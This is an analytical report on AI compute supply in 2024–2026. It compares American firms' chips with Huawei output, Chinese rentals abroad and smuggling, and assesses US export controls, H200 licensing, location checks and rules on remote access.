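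Amazon's own chips are the easiest to convert into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2 chips, each with 66% of an H100's arithmetic speed, and between 200,000 and a million older chips, each with about 20%. Together they equal 240,000 to 400,000 H100s.

Epoch AI estimates Google's TPU purchases from the accounts of Broadcom, which handles TPU production. Broadcom's revenue from custom AI chips was $8 billion to $8.5 billion in its 2024 financial year. Meta paid about $1 billion of that, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Google's TPUs that year cost $2,700 to $6,000 each, so it could have bought 1.2 million to 2.8 million chips. Omdia's figure of 1.5 million is within that range.

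The computing power of Google's 2024 TPU purchases is less certain. The Decoder reports an Epoch AI estimate that Google's TPUs, including those from earlier years, equalled at least 600,000 H100s when Nvidia had sold about 3 million H100-equivalents, probably around the middle of 2024. Epoch AI also puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 37% of Google's TPU spending in 2024 and 2025 came in 2024, which gives a rough ceiling of about 1.5 million for that year's purchases. The true figure must be well below that, because newer TPUs deliver more computing power per dollar and some of the 4 million date from 2023. A figure of 600,000 is a reasonable working estimate for 2024 but could easily be wrong by a third.

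Omdia's estimate of 1.5 million for Meta's own chips is hard to believe. Epoch AI notes that Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of them in total. The $1 billion that Meta paid Broadcom would also come to only about $660 per chip, less than half the price of the cheapest TPU. The table leaves out Meta's chips because most had a small fraction of an H100's computing power, and Microsoft's because too little public information exists to convert them to H100 equivalents.

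| Firm, 2024 | Hoppers | AMD chips (H100-equivalents) | Own chips (H100-equivalents) | Total | Total relative to Hoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 169,000 | none counted | about 600,000 | 770,000 | 4.6 times |
| Amazon | 196,000 | none counted | 240,000 to 400,000 | 440,000 to 600,000 | 2.2 to 3.0 times |
| Meta | 224,000 | 228,000 | small | 450,000 | 2.0 times |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 50,000 | none counted | 175,000 | 1.4 times |
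| Microsoft | 485,000 | 127,000 | unknown | 610,000 | 1.3 times |

Including other chips raises the five firms' total from 1.2 million to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents and moves Google from fourth place to first. Even if Google's TPU purchases were only half the figure assumed here, its total would still be nearly three times its Hopper count.

In-house chips have since become more important. Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025, and by the end of that year they made up almost four fifths of its computing power. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 930,000 H100s. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million, so even careful estimates of in-house chips can be far off until the owner publishes a number.

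### How many AI chips did Huawei make?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its main AI chip in 2024 was the Ascend 910B. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) rates the 910B at 38% of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic and about half its memory bandwidth. Huawei also began making the 910C, which combines two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) in one package.

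Published figures for Huawei's 2024 output differ by a factor of almost three:

| Figure | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Financial Times | 910Bs made |
| 400,000 | 36kr, a Chinese technology news site | 910Bs shipped |
| 450,000 | SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein | 910Bs |
| 507,000 | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | all Ascend chips shipped, mostly 910Bs |
| 550,000 | SemiAnalysis, during 2024 | 910Bs that Huawei was expected to sell |

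The highest number, from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China*, is a forecast taken from a Financial Times report published before the year ended. The next highest, 507,000, comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) and includes Huawei 910Cs, which SemiAnalysis put at about 50,000. Without them the figure is about 457,000, close to SemiAnalysis's other estimate of 450,000.

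The 200,000 figure probably covers only part of Huawei's supply. Blablová and Rahman use it, and their notes link the Financial Times' production estimates to the yield (the share of dies that work) at SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips. But Huawei also had about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, obtained in breach of export rules. Patel and colleagues say this stockpile kept Huawei supplied through 2024 and 2025. A count based on SMIC's production would miss chips that used those dies. Epoch AI suspects that a similar omission explains the US Commerce Department's estimate that a total of 200,000 Ascends were made in 2025.

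Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs in 2024, which together have the arithmetic capacity of 180,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 130,000 to 240,000. That is more than all the H20s Nvidia sold in China that year, which equaled 144,000 H100s. If Huawei made only 200,000 910Bs, those would equal about 70,000 H100s.

Those figures use rated speeds, and Huawei's chips fall further short of their ratings than Nvidia's do. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C delivered 60% of an H100's performance, although its rated speed is about 76% of the H100's. Developers also describe Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware.

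The Ascends are also weak in memory bandwidth. The 450,000 Ascends of 2024 had about as much memory bandwidth as 240,000 H100s, a fifth of what the H20s supplied. ByteDance and Tencent nonetheless planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. No public source gives the number of Ascends each cloud firm bought.

More is known about one cloud firm's purchases from Cambricon, a smaller maker. Cambricon's annual report for 2025 implies that it made about 25,000 Siyuan 590 chips in 2024, and press reports say that ByteDance bought around 20,000 of them. A Siyuan 590 counts as 0.26 of an H100, so all 25,000 added only about 6,500 H100-equivalents. Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips, and ChinaTalk estimates that they had sold 670,000 by early 2026, equivalent to only 96,000 H100s. It gives no figure for 2024.

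#### Output since 2024

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, equal in computing power to 530,000 H100s, and SemiAnalysis estimates almost the same number of chips. That year Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of computing power in China, partly because the US government had stopped H20 sales.

High-bandwidth memory limited Huawei's output more than dies did. Patel and colleagues calculate that China had obtained 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung and mostly in the month between the announcement of a US ban and its enforcement. That was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and Chinese suppliers to provide enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, so they forecast that Huawei's output would fall.

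Epoch AI instead estimates that Huawei's output will rise to 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. Half of those chips are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which probably avoids the shortage of high-bandwidth memory by using a slower, more common kind. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei still had some Samsung memory left, and expects only 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, close to the number Patel and colleagues forecast. Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 23 million H100-equivalents, 26 times Huawei's.

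#### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite images of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, help check how these chips are spread out. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat the units could remove, which shows how much power the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI servers, and moving fans suggested that three were running. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the Ascend chips it was selling four months earlier. They estimate about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

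Horinger has more than twice the arithmetic capacity of all the H20s ByteDance bought in 2024. But Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much as Horinger, roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which is nearly as much as all the Hoppers the five American firms bought in 2024. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. None of this capacity existed in 2024, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the first operating AI building to June 2025.

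### Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

Renting was lawful because, as McGuire notes, US rules stop Chinese companies from owning and operating restricted American chips but not from using them through the cloud. A ByteDance engineer can run code on an Oracle server in Malaysia while the server stays where Oracle lawfully installed it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) contrasts this with sales of the H200 in 2026, when the US government reportedly capped licences at 75,000 chips per customer but set no limit on renting better ones.

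The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Those chips have about as much arithmetic capacity as 37,500 H100s, and more than the 230,000 H20s Tencent bought in 2024.

ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese firms had remote access to about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents by early 2026, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from another Monte Carlo simulation. ChinaTalk gave a range of sizes to each known cluster for Chinese customers, the most uncertain being the one Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports, then multiplied the result to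 allow for undiscovered rentals. That multiplier is a guess, and the cloud companies ChinaTalk asked would not say how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

King's estimate is lower. The rentals that journalists and companies have reported add up to about 670,000 H100-equivalents, and King thinks the true number is probably near that. Her upper limit, 9 million, is roughly the computing power that cloud firms had left to rent out after supplying the leading American AI laboratories. This limit is loose because it covers customers all over the world.

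#### How much rental was there in 2024?

The 2024 figure must have been much smaller. ChinaTalk attributes most of its estimate to projects in Southeast Asia with leading-edge chips, and Nvidia did not sell Blackwells in volume until 2025. By Omdia's count, Oracle bought 175,000 Hoppers in 2023 and 2024 combined for all its customers worldwide, so ByteDance could have rented only some of them.

World supply gives a looser limit on Chinese rentals. Companies sold more than half of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If Chinese rentals had grown only as fast as that total, they would have been below about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. They probably grew faster, because the largest sites are newer, so the 2024 figure was probably lower. Assuming 100,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 shows how rentals would affect the comparison, but no one has measured the actual number.

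#### Can rented chips train models?

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use rented chips for large training runs, because of latency, the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre. A reader disputed this in a comment below the article, arguing that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

The reader is probably right that latency matters little when engineers in China train models on chips abroad. The heaviest data traffic during training is between chips in the same data centre. The engineers only need to send the code and training data, monitor the run and download the finished model, and a delay of a fraction of a second barely affects those tasks. Latency would be a serious problem if a firm split one training run between China and Malaysia. Reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train abroad also count against ChinaTalk's argument.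 Rented chips therefore belong in a comparison of training capacity.

Data restrictions matter more for inference, because serving users in China from abroad would send their questions out of the country. A Chinese firm could still use chips abroad to serve its foreign customers.

### ChinaTalk's total for China

Rented chips are the largest part of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power available to China in early 2026:

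| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's figure for China is just over 5%, mainly because it excludes smuggled and rented chips. Chinese companies own less than ChinaTalk's total suggests, since the first three rows, which cover chips in China, add up to 1.8 million. A comment on the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.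 This gives some support to the 1.8 million figure, but the precision is unknown and official totals may include old or idle equipment.

ChinaTalk also reached 2.8 million by a second method, which starts from the work China's chips do. It estimates that tasks such as answering users' prompts keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Dividing by 55% to allow for idle time gives 431,000 installed chips, and adding 128,000 for training brings the total to about 558,000. ChinaTalk then divides by 20%, its guess at the share of all Chinese chips working at any moment, to get 2.8 million.

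The agreement between the two methods only weakly supports the total. Changing the 20% to 10% or 30% gives 5.6 million or 1.9 million. The last step also seems to allow for idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes many of them. If the training chips run four months a year, as ChinaTalk assumes, only about 280,000 of the 558,000 would be working at a given moment. Dividing 280,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published total.

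### Which way each omission moves the 2024 comparison

The table starts with the lead in lawful Hoppers and shows how each omission changes it, first separately and then all three together. Counting rented chips for the Chinese firms raises their total and lowers the American one, because a Hopper that ByteDance rents from Oracle is already in the American total. The table assumes that the five American firms owned all 100,000 rented chips.

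| What the comparison includes | Five American firms (H100-equivalents) | China (H100-equivalents) | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful Hoppers only | 1.2 million | 150,000 | 8.0 to 1 |
| Plus AMD and in-house chips | 2.5 million | 150,000 | 16.7 to 1 |
| Plus Chinese-made chips | 1.2 million | 337,000 | 3.6 to 1 |
| Plus 100,000 rented chips | 1.1 million | 250,000 | 4.4 to 1 |
| All three | 2.4 million | 437,000 | 5.5 to 1 |
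| All three, plus Epoch AI's median for smuggling | 2.4 million | 596,000 | 4.0 to 1 |

Counting AMD and in-house chips widens the American lead, while counting Chinese-made and rented chips narrows it. If rented chips are left out, the other additions nearly cancel out, and the lead is 7.4 to 1. That figure depends heavily on how many chips Huawei made. The lead would be 6.3 to 1 at the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei's output, and 11 to 1 if Huawei made only the 200,000 chips that the Financial Times reported.

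Counting AMD's and Huawei's chips shifts the comparison of memory bandwidth towards the American firms. An MI300X reads its memory at 5.3 TB per second, so the three firms' AMD chips add as much bandwidth as 485,000 H100s, while Huawei's chips add the equivalent of 240,000 on the Chinese side. This turns near parity into an American lead of about 1.2 to 1, before counting any of Google's or Amazon's own chips.

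## What have export controls stopped, and what have they not?

US export controls left Chinese firms with weaker chips, raised the cost of computing power, and kept the largest clusters of Nvidia chips out of China. They did not stop those firms from buying nearly a million Hoppers in 2024, obtaining smuggled ones, or renting better chips abroad. By late 2026 the main barrier to lawful Hopper sales was the Chinese government, which was holding back H200s that the United States had licensed.

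### Quality, number and price

The table compares the best Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could lawfully buy with the best one on the American market. The numbers in brackets are total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing performance that US export rules use. The Blackwell figures are from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

| Period | Lawfully sold in China | Sold in the United States | Chinese chip's share of the American chip's TPP |
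|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | H800 (15,832) | H100 (15,832) | 100% |
| February to December 2024 | H20 (2,368) | H200 (15,832) | 15% |
| Early 2025 | H20 (2,368) | B200 (36,000) | 7% |
| 2026, with a licence | H200 (15,832) | B300 (54,000) | 29% |

The last row overstates the gap for most work, because the B300's figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, which no Hopper chip can do. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H200 is about 44% as fast as the B300. The rules restricted memory bandwidth much less. The H20 had more memory bandwidth than the H100, and no US rule limited the memory bandwidth of a finished chip until April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth.

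Before 2026 the rules also set no limit on how many permitted chips a Chinese firm could buy. China's purchases rose eightfold in 2024, but computing power grew only 24% because the chips were weaker.

The effect of export controls on price depends on how a firm got its chips. Matching one H100's arithmetic with H20s cost about $82,000, roughly three times the price of an H100 outside China. Smuggled H100s cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. But Grunewald and Fist cite a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Chips could be expensive to buy because new ones were hard to get, yet cheap to rent because many Chinese data centres were idle at the time.

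### Branwen's argument about large clusters

In *The State of Chinese AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2024) blamed these low Chinese prices more on weak demand than on smuggling, in reply to a question from the economist Scott Sumner. Branwen argued that the controls were working even though smugglers could get around them.

Branwen argued that building the most capable models requires one owner to run a very large, well-connected cluster on a single job for three months or more. Smugglers sell to many buyers, "a dozen here, a thousand there", so even hundreds of thousands of H100s in China would not add up to such a cluster. Elon Musk, by contrast, could order 100,000 GPUs and have them working within a year or so. On this view, the controls matter because they prevent chips from being concentrated under one owner, and a count of smuggled chips is weak evidence of whether they have failed.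 Branwen also thought that lifting the controls would change little, because he saw no interest in enormous training runs at Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent. He described his position as an extreme case made for the sake of argument and said he did not hold all of it strongly.

Records of chips inside China fit Branwen's account well. The best-documented large purchase of smuggled Hoppers, by the server company Sharetronic, was of about 2,200 chips. The biggest single deal that a broker described to reporters was for about 4,800. Xinjiang sites planned for 115,000 chips, but nobody has shown that any smuggled chips reached them. Musk's Colossus held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s in late 2025. Branwen had suggested asking after twelve months whether the world's best AI data centre was in mainland China, and it was not.

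Later developments weaken the argument. Within weeks, DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on only 2,048 lawful H800s. A medium-sized company could buy a cluster of that size, and it was enough to train a model close to the leading ones of 2024. Smuggling also grew beyond the suitcase trade that Branwen described. The Supermicro servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 could have held about 14,500 Hoppers, seven times as many as DeepSeek's cluster, although nobody has established that one owner got them all.

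The third development, renting, weakens Branwen's argument the most. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan gave it about 17 times the computing power of the V3 cluster, under one operator, without any of the chips entering China. Branwen was right about Hoppers in mainland China in 2024, but his argument does not hold for the computing power that Chinese firms could use.

### The limits of enforcement

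The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, is small for the job. Grunewald and Fist put its budget at $191 million in mid-2025, when the White House was asking Congress to raise it to $313 million. The extra $122 million is about what one Chinese appliance maker paid for 2,400 smuggled H100s. Grunewald and Fist also estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in profit in just three reported cases, compared with the $55 million BIS spent on export enforcement in a year.

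More money would pay for more inspections, which were needed when one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. But the Supermicro defendants allegedly prepared dummy servers to show both the manufacturer's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors. Grunewald and Fist therefore also want Congress to reward informants, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. Its programme pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalty and has brought in at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Smuggling depends on freight agents, warehouse staff and salespeople staying silent, so a large reward could be more effective than another inspector.

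A second problem, which extra staff would not fix, is that US law applies in places where US police cannot enforce it. Reselling the chips inside China is legal under Chinese law, and US prosecutors can try the people who diverted a chip only if those people are found in the United States or in a country that will extradite them.

A bigger budget also would not make officials decide to act. The Commerce Department took about two years to blacklist the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed after it began investigating, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

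### What happened after the H20 restriction of April 2025?

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, the only Hopper chip that could still legally be sold in China. Expecting this, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked Nvidia a few months earlier for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply. Nobody has published how many arrived before the requirement began, but any that did reduced its effect.

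Press reports put black-market sales of Nvidia chips at more than $1 billion over roughly the next three months. To check whether smuggling replaced the lost trade, the table compares $1 billion of smuggled chips with one quarter of lawful H20 sales at the 2024 rate. It assumes $50,000 per smuggled chip, the price in the large broker deals of 2024.

| | Chips | Arithmetic, in H100s | Memory bandwidth, in H100s |
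|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of H20 sales | 241,000 | 36,000 | 287,000 |
| $1 billion of smuggled chips, if all H100s | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| $1 billion of smuggled chips, if all B200s | 20,000 | 45,000 | 48,000 |

A B200 probably cost more than $50,000, so the last row is probably an overestimate. Smuggling could have made up for roughly half to all of the lost arithmetic, but no more than about a sixth of the lost memory bandwidth. The restriction therefore hurt firms that wanted to answer users' questions much more than firms that wanted to train models.

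The H20 restriction probably did not cause much of this smuggling either. The alleged Supermicro shipments began in late April, so the buyers must have ordered those servers before the restriction. Distributors were also starting to get Blackwells, which Chinese buyers would have wanted even if they could still buy H20s.

A few months later Washington announced that it would approve H20 sales again, but few sales followed. IFP reported in December 2025 that the United States had approved only limited quantities and that Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20 and of another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives. The H20's disappearance from the market is a poor measure of what US controls can do, because Washington blocked the chip for only a few months and Beijing blocked it after that.

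### The return of the H200

President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse such licences. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, qualifies for this review, as does AMD's MI325X.

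An applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips, which it may do by sampling
- the Chinese buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely

The second condition does limit sales to China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million Hoppers outside China by October 2025. Even if all of them had been H200s in American data centres, the condition would have allowed China only half that number, about 2.15 million.

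The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to bring the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, into the United States first, where the government collects a 25% duty. A customs notice from the Cargo Systems Messaging Service defines the taxed chips by two narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth, and the H200 falls within one of them. This route may have reduced Nvidia's sales. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Chinese officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips because they pass through American territory.

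#### From licence to delivery

The US licensed chip exports to China much faster than the chips were delivered. Bloomberg's *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reported in February 2026 that Nvidia had permission to export a small quantity, but had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would admit them. In March, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) cited reports that Beijing had agreed to the imports and that Washington might cap each customer at 75,000 chips, including AMD's. By May the US government had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy the chips, but Engadget reports that the buyers pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government.

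*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports". The first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent became public in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes a system in which Beijing admits limited numbers of the chips and each firm must keep outside the mainland most of those the United States allows it to buy.

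The numbers shrink at every stage.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD applied to sell | More than 3.4 million |
| BIS had licensed by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Implied by Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales from August to October | 75,000 to 96,000 |
| Reportedly obtained by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |

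Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026) attributes the first two figures to a House committee. The same data include 75,000 chips for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu, and 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries. Tencent's total is twice the reported cap, so the cap may apply to each legal entity rather than each group. James, however, gives the allowance as up to 100,000 per company.

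AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports 600,000 chips stored in Hong Kong and $2.4 billion in revenue, figures that are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 or more each, the stored chips would be worth at least $15 billion, so either Nvidia had not booked most of them as sales or the Hong Kong figure is too high. My estimate of 75,000 to 96,000 chips also assumes that all the revenue came from H200s, but Nvidia did not say so, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

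Hong Kong could not easily have run 600,000 Hoppers. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,470 watts per chip, including servers and networks, they would need about 880 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, the city cannot power the licensed chips.

#### The position in late 2026

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hoppers to China, but gave no reason. Three days later Bessent said he did not expect the policy to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. So Nvidia can still legally sell the H200 to China with a licence, but is not doing so. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that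 Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributed the low sales before the halt to China largely refusing to accept delivery.

A single allowance of 75,000 H200s would make a cluster with about 37 times the computing power of the one that trained V3. By issuing such licences, Washington gave up the restriction on concentration that Branwen thought was the controls' main effect. Large H200 clusters stayed out of mainland China in 2026 because Beijing refused to let the chips in.

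### Checking where a chip is

Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS make periodic proof of location a condition of exporting chips. The simplest method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that its owner cannot copy, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 100 km there and back:

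maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km of Singapore, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 km away at its nearest point.

Such a check would have exposed the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, since a replica has no key to sign with. It would also catch chips that someone installed, showed to inspectors and then shipped to China, because their responses would no longer come from the right place. It would identify the individual chip, so investigators could trace it to the exporter who sold it.

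A slow reply to the location check does not prove that a chip was smuggled, because a congested network also causes delay. A missing reply does not prove it either, because banks and defence contractors may have good reason to disconnect their chips from the internet, as smugglers can. The check cannot distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, which share a border, although US rules treat both as China. It would not cover chips that Nvidia sold without the software unless their owners installed it. Chips rented to ByteDance in a Malaysian data centre would pass the check because they are where they are supposed to be.

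According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*, Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software, which it offered to customers as an option while opposing a bill that would make it compulsory. A year later, after the Megaspeed scandal, the company said it would require buyers outside the United States to run the software. The bill still matters because Nvidia could drop that promise more easily than it could ignore a law.

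### Checking who rents the chips

Location checks and customer checks cover each other's gaps. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, covers renting. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that the seller knows will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 B200s.

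Most of the work falls on the seller, who must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not say, the seller is legally presumed to have known about the Chinese use unless it can clear up the doubt before shipping. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre also needs permission for chips it already has if it later starts renting above the limit to Chinese firms. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

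The rental trade had become so large that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies reported by The Vanguard USA. That is 10% to 14% of the company's current annual rate. Kress expects no effect because other customers are waiting for the chips.

Several kinds of rental remain possible:

- **Small rentals.** A Chinese laboratory with 757 H100s could repeat the main stage of V3's training in about 147 days, against the 54 days DeepSeek needed.
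- **Separate sites.** The limit applies to a data centre or a group of linked ones, so a firm could rent below it from several unconnected operators, although it could not easily pool them for one training run.
- **American data centres.** National Law Review notes that the text of the rule does not cover chips that never left the United States.
- **Recommendation systems.** Firms may still rent any amount of computing power that they use only to rank or suggest products and content. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that they need only file a report.
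- **False identities.** A front company that can deceive a server maker can also deceive a data centre.

The rule's legal footing is uncertain. BIS now says its 2023 rule already covered chips abroad if a Chinese firm used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that did this to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past rentals "contestable". BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power, and it had lobbied for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises that history, which a data centre operator could use in court.

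Congress could settle the question. The House has passed Representative Michael Lawler's remote-access bill, and the Senate has several bills on tracking chips and reviewing licences. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks and reports of diversion, may become part of the annual defence bill that Congress expects to pass in December 2026. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

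### Do the controls help Huawei?

Nvidia mainly objects that the controls push its Chinese customers toward its Chinese rivals. Jensen Huang made this case for months before the H200 decision, and Kress told investors in February 2026 that Chinese chipmakers could "disrupt the structure of the global AI industry over the long term". Nvidia argues that Chinese firms that cannot buy its chips buy Huawei's instead, which funds better Huawei chips. It says their engineers then learn Huawei's software and improve it, which removes the main reason to return to Nvidia. Kessler gave the government's version of the argument in January, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

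IFP replies that Huawei already sells everything it can make. Huawei's output depends on how many working chips the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can produce and how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei can get, so more demand would not increase it. Selling American chips to China would then add to the country's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. IFP also expected Beijing to guarantee demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington did.

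Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal about 880,000 H100s, and BIS licensed almost exactly that many H200-class chips. Had they all been delivered, they would have doubled the supply. IFP estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026, and that unlimited H200 sales would cut that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7.

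Events in 2026 supported IFP's view that Beijing wants to protect demand for Chinese chips, but contradicted its expectation that Chinese firms would buy H200s in large numbers. The firms wanted to buy them, but their government mostly stopped them. This also weakens Nvidia's case for the near term, since Nvidia did not win its Chinese customers back when it was allowed to sell to them.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether Huawei is short of buyers or short of parts. The evidence so far suggests it is short of parts, especially memory. But these shortages are largely caused by separate US controls on chipmaking equipment and memory. If Chinese suppliers overcome the shortages, Nvidia's argument becomes much stronger, because Huawei could then make every sale that Nvidia loses.
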